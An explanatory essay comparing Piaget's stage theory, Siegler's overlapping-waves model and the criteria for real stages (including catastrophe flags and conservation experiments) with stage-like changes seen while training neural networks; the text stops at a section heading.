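# Whether cognitive development proceeds in discrete stages or overlapping waves

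## Stages, strategies and neural network training

Psychologists have long argued over whether cognitive development, the change in thinking from infancy to adulthood, comes in stages. Jean Piaget (1896–1980), a Swiss psychologist, held that children's thinking passes through a fixed series of stages, each with its own organisation and different in kind from those before and after. Robert Siegler, an American psychologist, replied that a child of any age has several ways of solving a problem, and that development largely changes how often the child uses each one. A related question has since come up about artificial neural networks, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers who follow a network through its training now divide that training into stages too, and it isn't obvious whether those stages exist in the network or result from how the researchers measured it.

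A six-year-old might count on her fingers to solve 3 + 5 on Monday and recall the answer from memory on Tuesday. Her understanding of number may have reorganised, putting her in a new stage. Or she may already have been able to recall a few sums last week and may be counting on her fingers again by Thursday, using both strategies (identifiable ways of solving a problem) in slowly changing proportions. Two observations can't distinguish these explanations. Siegler and Campbell's *Diagnosing Individual Differences in Strategy Choice Procedures* notes that individual children often use different strategies only minutes apart, so Tuesday's answer is weak evidence of a lasting change. To tell the explanations apart, a psychologist would need to observe many more sums on many more days, and probably some other tasks in which a new understanding of number should also appear.

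### Piaget's stages and Siegler's waves

Piaget proposed four stages, and Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood*, a teaching module by Siegler, lists their approximate ages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about 2, infants know the world mainly by perceiving and handling it. In the preoperational stage, from 2 to 6 or 7, children can use words and drawings to stand for things, but they tend to focus on one dimension of a problem, such as the height of the water in a glass. In the concrete operational stage, from 6 or 7 to 11 or 12, children think logically in most situations but still can't design a fair experiment. For example, a boy who believes that weight alone controls the swing of a pendulum may hang the heaviest weight on the shortest string, push it hardest, and conclude that he was right. In the formal operational stage, from 11 or 12 through the rest of life, people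 can reason systematically enough to solve the pendulum problem, though according to Noba they tend not to reach this stage without schooling in scientific reasoning.

For Piaget, these periods are stages because each has its own structure of thought, meaning the organisation of the mental operations a child can perform. An operation is an action that the child can both carry out and undo in her head. For example, when an adult pours water from a wide glass into a narrow one, an older child can give three reasons why the amount is still the same: it is the same water, you could pour it back, and the new glass is taller but also thinner. A passage in New Learning Online's *Piaget’s Stages of Child Development* calls these arguments identity, simple reversibility and patterned relationships, and describes them as the beginnings of a single logical system. The operations are "concrete" because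 they still apply to particular objects.

If that is right, the structure belongs to the child's thinking in general, and a child who has it should reason in the same way about glasses of water, clay, coins and other problems that look different. This is a much stronger claim than saying that older children do better.

Siegler's alternative, the overlapping-waves model, is easiest to picture as a graph. The horizontal axis shows age, and the height of each curve is the percentage of problems on which children use a particular strategy, so the heights add up to 100 per cent at any age. In a strict stage theory, one curve would stay at 100 until the next replaced it. Siegler called this a staircase. In a passage from his book *Emerging Minds*, quoted in Time magazine, he describes accounts in which children think one way for an extended period (the tread) and then change suddenly. In his own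 graph, several curves are above zero at every age. The curve for the crudest strategy starts high and falls, those for intermediate strategies rise and then fall, and the curve for the most advanced rises late. Boom (2015), in *A new visualization and conceptualization of categorical longitudinal development*, gives the example of multiplication, where the strategies from crudest to most advanced are guessing, finger counting, repeated addition and retrieval from memory. New curves can also appear, because the model includes the discovery of new approaches as part of development, as the caption to Macmillan's *The overlapping-waves model* states.

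Siegler's graph was hypothetical, as Boom notes, but real data can look much like it. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 children in Switzerland from age 4½ to 7½. Children who used their fingers at a given session sometimes put up fingers for both numbers and counted them all. They did this for 21 per cent of the sums at the start, 29 per cent a year later and 4 per cent by the end. Over the three years, the share of sums they did without visible finger use grew from 51 to 80 per cent.

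Curves of this kind are not enough to decide between stages and overlapping waves. If 100 children each gave up finger counting overnight and for good, ten of them every month, the class's average use of it would fall from 100 per cent to zero over ten months. The curve would look like a wave even though no child ever mixed two strategies. Boom warns that a trend across a group need not have the shape of any individual's development. Researchers can also mistake waves for stages. *Learning in Waves* (Bower, 2001) describes how traditional researchers weed out the variation in children's attempts to find the typical strategy for each age, and Siegler complains that this habit produces the staircase pattern of stages.

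### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It combines input numbers with these parameters to produce output numbers. Before training, the parameters are usually random, so the output is useless. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, reports that modern language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, far too many for anyone to set by hand.

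Training sets a neural network's weights by repeated correction. A training program gives the network an example, compares the output with the right answer, and calculates the size of the error as a single number, called the loss. For a network that predicts the next word of a text, the standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If that probability was 20 per cent, the loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. At 25 per cent the loss would be about 1.39, and at 100 per cent it would be zero.

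The program then calculates, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It moves each parameter a little way in the direction that lowers it:

new value = old value − (learning rate × slope of the loss)

The learning rate is a small number that keeps the steps short. In gradient descent, the program takes many of these steps, normally using a batch of examples for each one, and the loss generally falls.

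The network's parameters change in small steps, but its behaviour can still change abruptly, because a small adjustment may be enough to make a partly formed mechanism useful.

During training, researchers save copies of a network's parameters at intervals. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working network as it was at that moment. Researchers can test it years later on thousands of new questions without changing it. They can't do this with a child, who may learn from the test itself.

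The first neural networks used in the debate about stages were small connectionist models, which psychologists began building in the 1980s as theories of how children learn. These models consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of its connection, adds the results, and passes a number on. The connection strengths are the model's parameters. The modeller doesn't write in rules, such as one for the past tense of verbs, and whatever the network learns about verbs is spread across its connections. Psychologists chose training examples that resembled what a child might encounter, then checked whether the network's errors appeared in the same order as children's.

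### The transformer and its parts

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their developers wanted them to predict text well and did not base them on a theory of child development. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a list of numbers, updates that list through a series of layers, and then uses the final version to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

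Attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, do much of the revising. For each token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings in information from those positions in those proportions. Kendiukhov divides the head into two circuits, one that determines which positions it draws on and one that determines what it carries over from them.

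A trained transformer can use information in its input to solve a task without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, if a text explains that a "blicket" is a kind of spoon, the model can use the word correctly three sentences later, but it loses this ability once the explanation is no longer in its input. The capacity for in-context learning does come from training, so researchers can ask when in training it appears.

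The best-understood mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Thornbury" and the text has now reached "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Thornbury". (Treat the name as one token, for simplicity.) It needs help from another head in an earlier layer:

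1. The earlier head, a previous-token head, adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "Thornbury" now carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it.
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head matches the current token against these records, finds the position of "Thornbury", and copies that token forward as its prediction.

An induction head builds on the output of another head, so the mechanism needs at least two layers in the simplified transformers where researchers first worked it out, which consisted almost entirely of attention heads. Kendiukhov contrasts it with a single such layer, which mostly detects pairs and triples of tokens that were common in the training text. The induction head is more general because it works on names and sequences that did not appear in that text.

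Researchers test whether a head does such a job by disabling it, a method called ablation, and measuring how much worse the model performs. They either set the head's output to zero or replace it with the head's output from unrelated text. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information such as a word's part of speech from the network's internal numbers. Ablation provides better evidence because, as Kendiukhov stresses, a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it.

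### Why compare children with networks

Developmental psychology and the study of neural network training are compared because they share a problem of inference. Psychologists cannot observe the structure of thought directly, so they infer it from answers, solution times and gestures at a series of ages. Researchers who study a network can inspect every parameter, but a list of a billion numbers is not an explanation, so in practice they also infer what the network is doing from measurements at a series of checkpoints. Kendiukhov calls this line of work developmental interpretability and likens it to embryology, and the study of a finished network to anatomy. In both fields, researchers choose what to measure and how often, and either choice can create an apparent boundary between stages or hide a real one.

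In Piaget's original test of whether infants search for a hidden toy, they have to wait before reaching, and towards the end of the first year they change quite quickly from not searching to searching. But Noba also cites a study by Adele Diamond that varied the wait. Infants found the toy after waits of up to 2 seconds at 6 months and up to 4 seconds at 7 months, with longer waits at later ages. A test with one long delay makes this steady growth look like a jump. Noba concludes that whether development is continuous depends on "how you look at it and how often you look".

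The same thing can happen with a network. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, it scores about 3 per cent. At 70 per cent per digit it scores 17 per cent, and at 90 per cent it scores 59. The score rises sharply even though the underlying skill grows evenly. Some researchers have argued that the sudden abilities of large language models are a "mirage" of this sort. Kendiukhov reports that others still found the jumps when they used continuous measures. It seems safest to check each claimed jump separately. Whether a real jump amounts to a stage depends on further criteria, such as a fixed order and a difference in kind.

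None of this assumes that networks develop as children do. Some people think the resemblance goes deep, and Kendiukhov's review collects several parallels, including a progression in language models from babbling to syntax to meaning. Some of the parallels are weak. In one line of work, researchers asked trained models to write like children of various ages, and the language grew more complex as the pretended age increased. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so this imitation can't show how the models themselves developed.

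The differences between children and language models are also large. Kendiukhov notes that language models need orders of magnitude more data than children to learn a language. A child has a body and a growing brain, and chooses many of her own experiences, whereas a language model in its main phase of training gets text that someone else selected and a single measure of error. An abrupt change in a transformer is therefore no evidence that Piaget was right about seven-year-olds. Lessons about method can still carry over from one field to the other, for instance that an average over many individuals, or an all-or-nothing score, can misrepresent how something changed.

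## What a change must show to be called a stage

Piaget thought his stages were real features of development, not "subjective cuts arbitrarily made by the research worker". Between 1956 and 1960, he and his colleague Bärbel Inhelder published criteria for telling a real stage from a convenient division. *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory* (Brainerd, 1978) gathers five of these criteria and examines each one.

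### The five Genevan criteria

Invariant sequence means that the stages come in the same order everywhere, though not necessarily at the same age. In Piaget's example, children in New Guinea might grasp Euclidean ideas, such as length and angle, years earlier or later than children in Geneva. Children in both places should grasp topological ideas first, such as whether a point lies inside or outside a closed curve.

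Cognitive structure means that each stage has its own system of operations. In Piaget's snail problem, a snail shell sits on a strip of card, and both can move towards or away from a line on the table. You can do four things to these movements: leave them alone, reverse the snail's, reverse the card's, or reverse both. Any two of these in succession have the same effect as one of the four. For example, if you reverse the snail's movement and then reverse both, only the card's ends up reversed. Piaget reported that children understand each movement and its opposite but can't combine the snail's movement with the card's until adolescence. Children also seemed unable to solve other problems with the same fourfold pattern until adolescence, so he took the pattern to be a structure of formal operational thought.

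Integration means that a later stage contains the earlier one. A child can reorder a row of counters, and Inhelder held that adolescents build on this ability when they systematically work out every possible combination.

Consolidation means that each stage completes one set of abilities while it prepares the next. In the preoperational stage, a child comes to see that poured water is still the same water. This prepares her for conservation, the understanding that the amount hasn't changed either. Some of Piaget's followers thought that consolidation also implied an order within a stage, so that children would conserve the quantity of a lump of clay before its weight, and its weight before its volume. Piaget used the term horizontal décalage for mastering the same logical operation at different ages in different tasks.

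Equilibration means that each stage is a fairly stable balance in the child's thinking, more stable than the one before. The Genevans never said what this would look like in data. Brainerd took it to mean that new skills should arrive in spurts with quiet periods between them, much as children shoot up in height around puberty. Inhelder similarly suggested that children lack concrete operations before five or six, then acquire them rapidly, and have nearly all of them by eight.

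### Whether a stage has to arrive suddenly

In his 1971 analysis of what a stage theory implies, *Stage-Related Properties of Cognitive Development*, the American psychologist John Flavell held that moving from one stage to the next entails a change in kind. Van der Maas and Molenaar later started from the same point in *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (1992). But a change in kind can be slow. If a city goes from horses to motor cars over thirty years, it still ends up with a different kind of transport. Reviewers of the evidence, including Flavell, had largely agreed by then that the skills of a stage develop smoothly across its whole age range, as Brainerd reports.

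According to Thomas Berndt, a Yale psychologist who replied to Brainerd, Flavell also suggested that a stage theory could hold even if children acquired the abilities of one stage at different times. This makes the theory easier to defend, but if the abilities of a stage don't have to develop suddenly or together, psychologists need some other reason to group them. Berndt thought that nobody had yet found one.

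### Brainerd's objection and the replies to it

Brainerd separated three uses of the word "stage": as a metaphor, as a description of behaviour that changes with age, and as an explanation of that behaviour. For a stage to count as an explanation, he required the theorist to describe the behaviour, propose causes for the change, and give a way to measure those causes without measuring the behaviour itself. Suppose a mother asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb, and a psychoanalyst answers that he is in the oral stage. If the only evidence for the oral stage is that babies suck things, the answer just repeats that he sucks his thumb. By contrast, a biologist who says that a salamander embryo bends because it has reached the "flexure stage" can check its nervous system without relying on the bending.

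Brainerd argued that Piaget's stages only describe behaviour, and that the five criteria don't show otherwise. Multiplying whole numbers is repeated addition, so valid tests could never show that a child can multiply but can't add. Brainerd called this kind of fixed order a measurement sequence, because the tests guarantee it. He thought many of Piaget's sequences were similar. For instance, a child can't still believe that two rows of counters match after someone spreads one out unless she could match them to begin with. Integration and consolidation have the same weakness, since researchers would test them by looking for a fixed order.

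He also doubted that a structure could belong to only one stage. The fourfold pattern of the snail problem also fits number conservation, where an experimenter can lengthen or shorten either of two rows. Children solve that problem years before adolescence. Berndt answered that younger children need only part of the structure, because they can reason that the longer row would match the other again if it were pushed back together, and they don't have to combine operations on both rows.

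Brainerd would have found only the equilibration criterion persuasive, because spurts in development would suggest that a group of skills had a common cause. But in the evidence he reviewed, some concrete operational skills, such as putting things in order of size, appeared before the stage was supposed to begin, and others, such as comparing a class with one of its subclasses, appeared after it was supposed to end.

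Several replies from other researchers, published alongside the article, attacked the idea of a measurement sequence. Berndt pointed out that children might memorize multiplication tables before they could add. Ellen Markman of Stanford imagined children who conserve weight before quantity because they can check weight on a scale. She admitted that real children don't develop this way, but argued that because they logically could, the usual order is a discovery about children. Kurt Fischer of the University of Denver reported a real case, in which preschool children unexpectedly managed a pretend story with three independent dolls before one with only two. These replies seem right. Some of Piaget's sequences may be true by definition, but researchers have to show this case by case.

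There was more disagreement about explanation. Flavell argued that if a general way of thinking really produces a child's answers, it explains them even when nobody knows how the child acquired it. Robert Ennis, an education specialist at the University of Illinois, added that scientists used atoms and genes as explanations before they could measure them separately. Even "the boss shouted because she's in a grumpy mood" explains a little, since it rules out an employee's mistake as the cause.

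This shows that Brainerd's demand was too strict as a definition of explanation, but not that Piaget's explanations were good. Genes accounted for many different observations at once, and a stage must likewise account for performance on many different tasks. Fischer thought Piaget's theory failed this test because it was often wrong about the order in which skills develop and usually wrong about which skills develop together. He also warned that a correlation is poor evidence for a shared structure when the children differ in age. In his laboratory's sample of two- to seven-year-olds, progress in classifying objects correlated at 0.88 with shoe size.

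### The transition signs

Van der Maas and Molenaar, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, proposed looking at the change itself, using catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with systems that change suddenly when conditions change gradually. You can picture the state of such a system as a ball at the bottom of a valley. As conditions change, a second valley forms beside the first, with a ridge between them. For a while the ball could rest in either. Then the first valley disappears and the ball rolls into the second. *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1995) treats the transition as the whole period in which both resting places exist, and the jump between them as one event within that period.

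The physicist Robert Gilmore had worked out behavioural signs of such a change, known as catastrophe flags. Van der Maas and Molenaar matched these flags to data that psychologists could collect.

If a change is a move from one stage to the next, children's scores on a test of twenty related problems should form two peaks, one near zero and one near twenty. Few children should score around ten, because that score falls in an "inaccessible region" between the stages, where no child can settle. But scores will also form two peaks if half the class has had lessons on the topic, or if the problems are so alike that a child who solves one solves them all. All-or-nothing scoring can also leave few scores in the middle. Researchers have also disagreed about how many peaks to expect. In 1970 Peter Bentler found two peaks in the conservation scores of 560 children and counted this as evidence against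 stages, because he had expected a third peak for children in transition. Van der Maas and Molenaar counted the same result as evidence for stages, because on their account children do not settle in transition.

When researchers test the same child repeatedly, a sudden jump appears as scores that stay low, rise steeply within a session or two, and then stay high. A rapid but continuous rise looks much the same in noisy data, and widely spaced tests can make even slow growth look steep.

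Hysteresis means switching to a new behaviour at one value of a condition and back at a different value when the condition is reversed. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman imagined a frightened dog that attacks only when it becomes very angry, but keeps attacking after some of the anger has passed. A researcher looking for hysteresis needs a condition that can be turned up and down, which rules out age, but she could vary how much a child has to attend to at once. But a child who repeats her last answer out of habit would also switch late in both directions.

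Hysteresis can occur without a new stage. Peter Preece proposed that a young child who watches someone roll clay into a sausage will call it heavier because it is longer, then lighter because it is thinner, and will switch back at a different length when the rolling is reversed. Both answers are wrong, and the child stays in the preoperational stage throughout. A lack of hysteresis doesn't rule out a new stage, because some systems move to a more stable state as soon as one exists.

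Divergence means that a very small difference at the start leads to a large difference later. If fear and anger rise together in Zeeman's dog, a slight difference between them determines whether it attacks or flees, and it won't stay indifferent. Van der Maas and Molenaar linked divergence in children to Fischer's claim that spurts appear only under the best testing conditions. The distribution of scores should then have one peak under poor conditions and two under good ones. However, two children who looked alike at first may have differed in some way that nobody measured, and better conditions may simply make the test easier for some children than for others.

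Raised variability means that a child's answers become inconsistent around the time of the change. She solves a problem, fails an equivalent one, and later settles down. Guessing, boredom and steady growth can all have the same effect. If a child's chance of a correct answer is *p*, the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 when *p* is 10 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent, and 0.09 at 90 per cent. A child who gradually replaces one strategy with another will therefore be most variable halfway through, without any jump. If she alternates within a test, she will also get a middling total, so raised variability is compatible with an empty middle region of scores only if the unsettled period is short.

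Gilmore's list also includes two responses to disturbance. Near a transition, a disturbance has a larger effect than usual, and the system takes longer to settle afterwards. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggested that training could serve as the disturbance, in which case it would mainly help children who are already close to a transition.

They expected the signs to occur together, with hysteresis as a possible exception, and argued that an acceleration might produce two peaks and a jump but not the full set. Since gradual growth can also raise variability, the case for a stage seems to depend heavily on hysteresis and divergence, which are the hardest signs to test. Psychologists have since looked for several of the signs in children and in small neural networks, most fully with the balance scale.

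### Why the causes must change continuously

Van der Maas and Molenaar count a jump as a transition only if its causes change continuously. Water boils abruptly although its temperature has been rising smoothly, so the abruptness comes from the water. If a child's reading score leaps in the month she starts school, the abruptness may come entirely from the school. Likewise, if researchers switch a network to new training text at step 10,000 and its behaviour jumps at that step, the jump is no evidence that the network reorganised itself.

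A modeller can break the condition without changing the environment. In their 1995 chapter, van der Maas and Molenaar note that a model can contain a threshold, a rule that changes behaviour once a variable passes some value. Such a model describes a jump but doesn't explain it, because the modeller built the jump into it.

Not everyone accepts the condition. Van der Maas and Molenaar mention other researchers who allowed causes such as entering a new school. Brainerd would probably have accepted schooling too, since he wanted evidence that a group of skills shared a cause, and schooling is a measurable cause. The researchers disagree because they are asking different questions. An abrupt change in schooling could explain why several skills improve together without showing whether the child's thinking has reorganised.

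The condition is hard to check in children because nobody knows for certain what drives the change. Van der Maas and Molenaar suggested short-term memory or general cognitive capacity, but said psychologists had not reached a consensus.

### Six stage criteria

Six questions come out of these disputes, and different people have treated different ones as essential.

| Stage criterion | Question | Who requires it |
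|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Do the periods come in the same order in different individuals and environments? | Piaget and Inhelder |
| Difference in kind | Does the new period have a different organisation, beyond greater speed or accuracy? | Piaget and Flavell |
| Coherence across tasks | Do tasks that depend on the same organisation change together? | Piaget, with exceptions for horizontal décalage |
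| Abruptness | Is the change rapid while its causes vary continuously? | Van der Maas and Molenaar |
| Rarity of mixed states | Are few individuals between the two periods at any time, and do they pass through quickly? | Van der Maas and Molenaar |
| Independent cause | Can researchers identify the cause without relying on the behaviour it explains? | Brainerd, for any stage that explains behaviour |

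Piaget's broad stages are most open to challenge on the criterion of coherence. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) accepted that thinking involves structures, but questioned whether there are broad stages, each with its own kind of structure. A psychologist could agree with them and still look for a stage within a single domain, such as number. Flavell expected the field to move in that direction.

The evidence on abruptness was weaker in 1978 than Brainerd suggested. Sue Taylor Parker, an anthropologist, objected that most of his data came from different children at different ages, so averaging could have hidden jumps in individual children. The biologist Herman Epstein reported a possible independent cause, spurts in brain growth at about ages six to eight and ten to thirteen, close to Piaget's boundaries. But the anatomist Kathleen Gibson, also replying to Brainerd's article, presented evidence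 that the cortex matures gradually throughout childhood. Even if Epstein was right, someone would still have to show that children whose brains grew earlier also changed their thinking earlier.

### The weak and strong senses of "stage"

In the weak sense, a stage is a useful label for a period. A parent who says her baby is at the crawling stage lets a visitor know to shut the stair gate, but doesn't explain crawling. Brainerd did not object to Piaget's stages in this sense. Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein later took a similar position in *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, treating stages as descriptions and looking elsewhere for the principles that explain development. A weak stage needs only a recognisable difference between one period and the next. A fixed order makes the label more useful, because you then know what to expect.

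A stage in the strong sense requires a difference in kind and some coherence across tasks, because otherwise there is no distinct organisation to talk about. It also requires a cause that researchers can identify separately from the behaviour, although Flavell and Ennis would accept a stage as an explanation before anyone had found its cause. Abrupt change and rare mixed states are not strictly necessary, since reorganisation can be slow, but they are evidence against Siegler's alternative, in which the frequencies of different strategies shift slowly. This is a poor description of a child who moves from one strategy to another within a week and never goes back. However, if a child has mixed the same three strategies for two years, a psychologist who puts her in a single stage has to explain what the three have in common.

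## Conservation tasks and the dispute over Piaget's stages

Piaget meant his stages in the strong sense, and psychologists have debated that claim mostly using conservation tasks. In these tasks, an experimenter shows a child two equal quantities, changes how one looks while the child watches, and asks whether they are still equal.

In *Cognitive Development*, Gelman (1978) describes the number task. The experimenter lays out a row of ten red checkers and a row of ten blue ones, with each red checker facing a blue one, and asks whether the rows have the same number. Five-year-olds and eight-year-olds both say they do. The experimenter then spreads out the red row and asks again. Eight-year-olds still say the rows have the same number, but five-year-olds now say the longer row has more.

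In the liquid task, the child first agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount. The experimenter pours one into a taller, thinner glass, asks again whether the amounts are the same, and usually asks for a reason. Most four- and five-year-olds say the taller column has more, according to the caption to Macmillan's *Procedures used to test conservation of liquid quantity, solid quantity, and number*, and they think the longer of two clay sausages has more clay. By about seven or eight, most children get the liquid task right. Piaget also met children in between, who said "the same" when the water levels differed slightly but changed their minds when the levels differed a lot.

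Younger children fail conservation tasks even when they can count. UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, an account of Piaget's experiments, describes children who can count to ten or twenty but still confuse number with size and arrangement. About two years later, children volunteer that the number must stay the same unless somebody adds or removes something.

Piaget attributed the change to reversible operations. On his account, a five-year-old judges by length because she can't undo the spreading in her head. An eight-year-old can, so she knows that spreading can't have changed the number. Piaget cared so much about children's reasons because a child who recounts both rows and correctly says "the same" may not see that the number had to stay the same.

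### One argument, learned several times

If a single system of operations produced these answers, a child who had it should be able to use it across conservation tasks. But Gelman and Baillargeon cite Piaget's own report that children don't conserve number before 6 or 7, the amount of clay in a ball before 8, or its weight before 10. Volume comes later, at about 11 or 12. This lag, called horizontal décalage, is a problem for Piaget because the same reasoning applies to each property. An eight-year-old may explain that a clay sausage has as much clay as before because you could roll it back into a ball, and then say that the sausage weighs less. Piaget suggested that some properties of objects resist children's operations more than others, but without a way to measure that resistance, this mostly restates the problem.

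Piaget's defenders can fairly reply that he never expected all concrete operations to arrive together. Gelman and Baillargeon accept this, so they don't treat the low correlations between Piagetian tasks as decisive. But Piaget also made more specific predictions about which abilities depend on which. Lautrey (2018) explains in *Cognitive Development Is a Reconstruction Process that May Follow Different Pathways* that, for Piaget, a child builds the concept of number from the ability to put things in order and the understanding that a class contains its subclasses. Yet most children conserve number by 6 or 7 and don't reliably see that a bunch of roses and tulips has more flowers than roses until 9 or 10. They can't have built their concept of number from an understanding of classes that they didn't yet have.

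The order also varied between children. In a longitudinal study by Carol Tomlinson-Keasey and her colleagues, which Gelman and Baillargeon review, 13 children understood classes and subclasses before they conserved amount, 12 did so after, and 13 passed both tests at the same time. In Piaget's theory, conserving liquid should also go with understanding compensation, that the new glass is taller but thinner. When other researchers tested this, more than a third of the children showed patterns the theory rules out, such as conserving without understanding compensation. Piaget eventually abandoned his original account of number, and Gelman and Baillargeon point out that his general idea could survive the loss of any one prediction. The abandoned account would still need a replacement that made its own predictions.

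### Training children to conserve

Piaget thought that children learn by fitting new information into structures they already have, so a lesson should do little for a child who has no relevant structure. For years, most psychologists believed that training had no effect on conservation. A 1969 study by the American psychologist Rochel Gelman helped change this view.

Gelman worked with five-year-olds who had failed tests of number, length, liquid and clay. Each child in the training group received 32 sets of six problems, half about number and half about length. On a number problem, the child saw three rows of chips, picked two with the same number (or, on other trials, a different number), and learned whether the choice was right. In the first problem of each set, length and number led to the same choice. In the next four, the experimenter rearranged the chips so that a child who went by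 length would be wrong. The last problem had no misleading cue, so Gelman could check whether the child could judge number at all.

After this training, the children answered nearly all the number and length questions correctly and could justify their answers. They also answered most of the liquid and clay questions correctly, although the training had involved neither material. The gains lasted for the two to three weeks that Gelman followed them.

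This result partly supports Piaget. Children who learned about rows of chips and sticks also improved with water and clay, as expected if the tasks depend on a shared mental structure. But it's a problem for his timetable, because 192 short problems seem too few to build a new system of logic. Gelman later argued that training often uncovers an understanding the child already has.

In a 1978 study by Ron Gold, five-year-olds did eight preliminary problems in which they counted two rows and then said whether the numbers were the same. Of the 29 children, 22 passed one standard test of number conservation and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 19 of them passed a test of liquid conservation. A control group of 19 children saw the same rows but weren't told to count, and none of them passed any of the conservation tests. Gilbert Botvin and Frank Murray found that first-graders who had failed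 could learn to conserve just by listening to other children give conflicting answers.

Fast learning doesn't prove that a child already knew the answer, though, because people sometimes learn new things quickly. Piaget's colleagues also reported that training works best with children who already show some signs of conservation, and five-year-olds are close to the usual age for conserving. The explanations that Botvin and Murray collected are more informative. Children who had conserved from the start tended to say that you could pour the water back, or that one dimension made up for the other. Newly trained children tended to say that nobody had added or taken anything away. Gelman agrees with Botvin and Murray that the trained children's explanation reflects an earlier form of understanding. If so, a child can conserve before she has the reversible operations that Piaget thought it required.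 A Piagetian can avoid this conclusion by refusing to count the trained children as conservers, but then needs a stricter test of conservation than the standard one.

### The naughty teddy

In the standard task, an adult asks a question, deliberately moves some checkers, and asks the same question again. A child might reasonably suppose that the move mattered, or that her first answer was wrong. In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson, at the University of Edinburgh, tested this with 80 children aged about four to six. Each child did the standard task and a version in which a "naughty" teddy bear messed up the checkers, which made the change look like an accident and gave the experimenter an ordinary reason to ask again. The children were much more likely to conserve when the teddy made the change. JoVE, a journal of filmed experiments, now teaches a version of the method as an example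 of how task demands (here, a child's assumptions about what the experimenter wants) can affect results.

The teddy may have helped simply by distracting the children. While watching a toy misbehave, they might not have looked closely at the row, and might have repeated "the same" without thinking. An experimenter could test this by having the teddy occasionally steal a checker and seeing whether the children notice.

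Misunderstanding the repeated question also can't be the whole explanation, because eight-year-olds hear it twice too and stick to their answer. Ellen Markman gave four- and five-year-olds the number task in two versions that differed in a single word. Some children heard about "soldiers" or "trees", and others about an "army" or a "forest". The first group did badly, while the second averaged 3.2 correct answers out of 4 and could explain them. Both groups saw the same rows and answered the same repeated question, so neither the misleading length nor the repetition was enough to make children fail. Perhaps a word like "army" leads a child to think about the group as a whole, and number is a property of the whole group.

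### What counts as operational reasoning

Orlando Lourenço and Armando Machado replied to these and other criticisms in *In Defense of Piaget's Theory* (1996). They argued that many critics had changed the tasks so much that children could pass without operational reasoning, and had then credited the children with the ability Piaget described.

In Gelman's "magic" studies, children between 2½ and 5 learned to expect a small set of objects, which the experimenter then secretly changed. When the experimenter removed an object, the children said that somebody must have taken it. When the experimenter spread out the row instead, they noticed but said that the number was still the same. Gelman concluded that preschoolers already distinguish changes that affect number from those that don't.

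But with two or three objects, a child can find the number directly, by counting or just by looking. Piaget asked whether she knows that two matched rows stay equal even when she doesn't know how many checkers each contains. Gelman largely concedes this difference. She reports that young children reason well only about sets of roughly two to five, and seem to need a specific number before they reason at all, whereas older children can work from the matching alone. Lautrey tries to reconcile these findings with evidence that even infants can keep track of up to three objects and show surprise when one is secretly removed. He thinks that infants and schoolchildren both keep track of quantity but use different mental structures, so an early success would be real without showing the ability that eight-year-olds have.

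Lourenço and Machado also challenged how critics separated competence from performance. A critic may say that a child understands conservation (competence) but fails because the task strains her memory or vocabulary (performance). Lourenço and Machado worried that researchers who keep removing such demands will also remove the need to reason. Since a hard test misses some children who understand and an easy one passes some who don't, each proposed obstacle needs its own evidence. The evidence on vocabulary is negative, since researchers taught four- and five-year-olds to use "more" and "less" correctly and this had no relation to whether they conserved. The evidence for memory is better, since John Rybash and his colleagues found signs that some children fail the liquid task because they forget how the glasses looked at the start.

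Lourenço and Machado held that Piaget's structures describe the form of a piece of reasoning, not a mechanism inside the child that should switch on in every task at once. On this view décalage, as when a child reasons operationally about clay but not about weight, is no objection to the theory. This seems right as a reading of much of what Piaget wrote, but if a child can have the structure for one problem and lack it for the next, her stage is a poor predictor of how she'll do on a new problem. In defending Piaget this way, Lourenço and Machado come close to accepting Brainerd's earlier complaint that the stages only describe behaviour.

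### Stages set by processing capacity

The neo-Piagetians Robbie Case, Kurt Fischer and Graeme Halford kept the idea of stages but replaced Piaget's general logical structures with limits on how much a child can process at once.

Halford counted the variables that a person has to relate in a single step. To understand why the poured water is the same amount, a child has to relate three variables (height, width and quantity), and Halford thought that most children under about five could handle only two. Case emphasised working memory, the information a person can hold in mind while using it, and described separate conceptual structures for domains such as number and space. Fischer argued that children build skills in particular contexts and reach their best level only with practice and support. All three accounts allow a child to be further ahead in one domain than in another, so uneven development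 is not the problem for them that it was for Piaget's theory.

The main advantage over Piaget is that researchers can measure capacity without a conservation task. For example, Case and his colleagues had children count the dots on several cards in a row and then recall the totals. Children who counted faster could recall more. When adults had to count with nonsense words, they slowed to about the speed of a six-year-old, and their recall fell to about a six-year-old's level. So capacity in this sense depends partly on practice, and may grow without any sudden change in the brain.

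Capacity doesn't explain every décalage. The clay and weight tasks involve the same number of variables, related in the same way, yet children solve them about two years apart. Neo-Piagetians can attribute the gap to differences in experience, since children can see an amount of clay but have to feel its weight. That may well be right, but the explanation then depends on what children have learned about clay and scales as well as on their stage.

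### Siegler's study of five-year-olds

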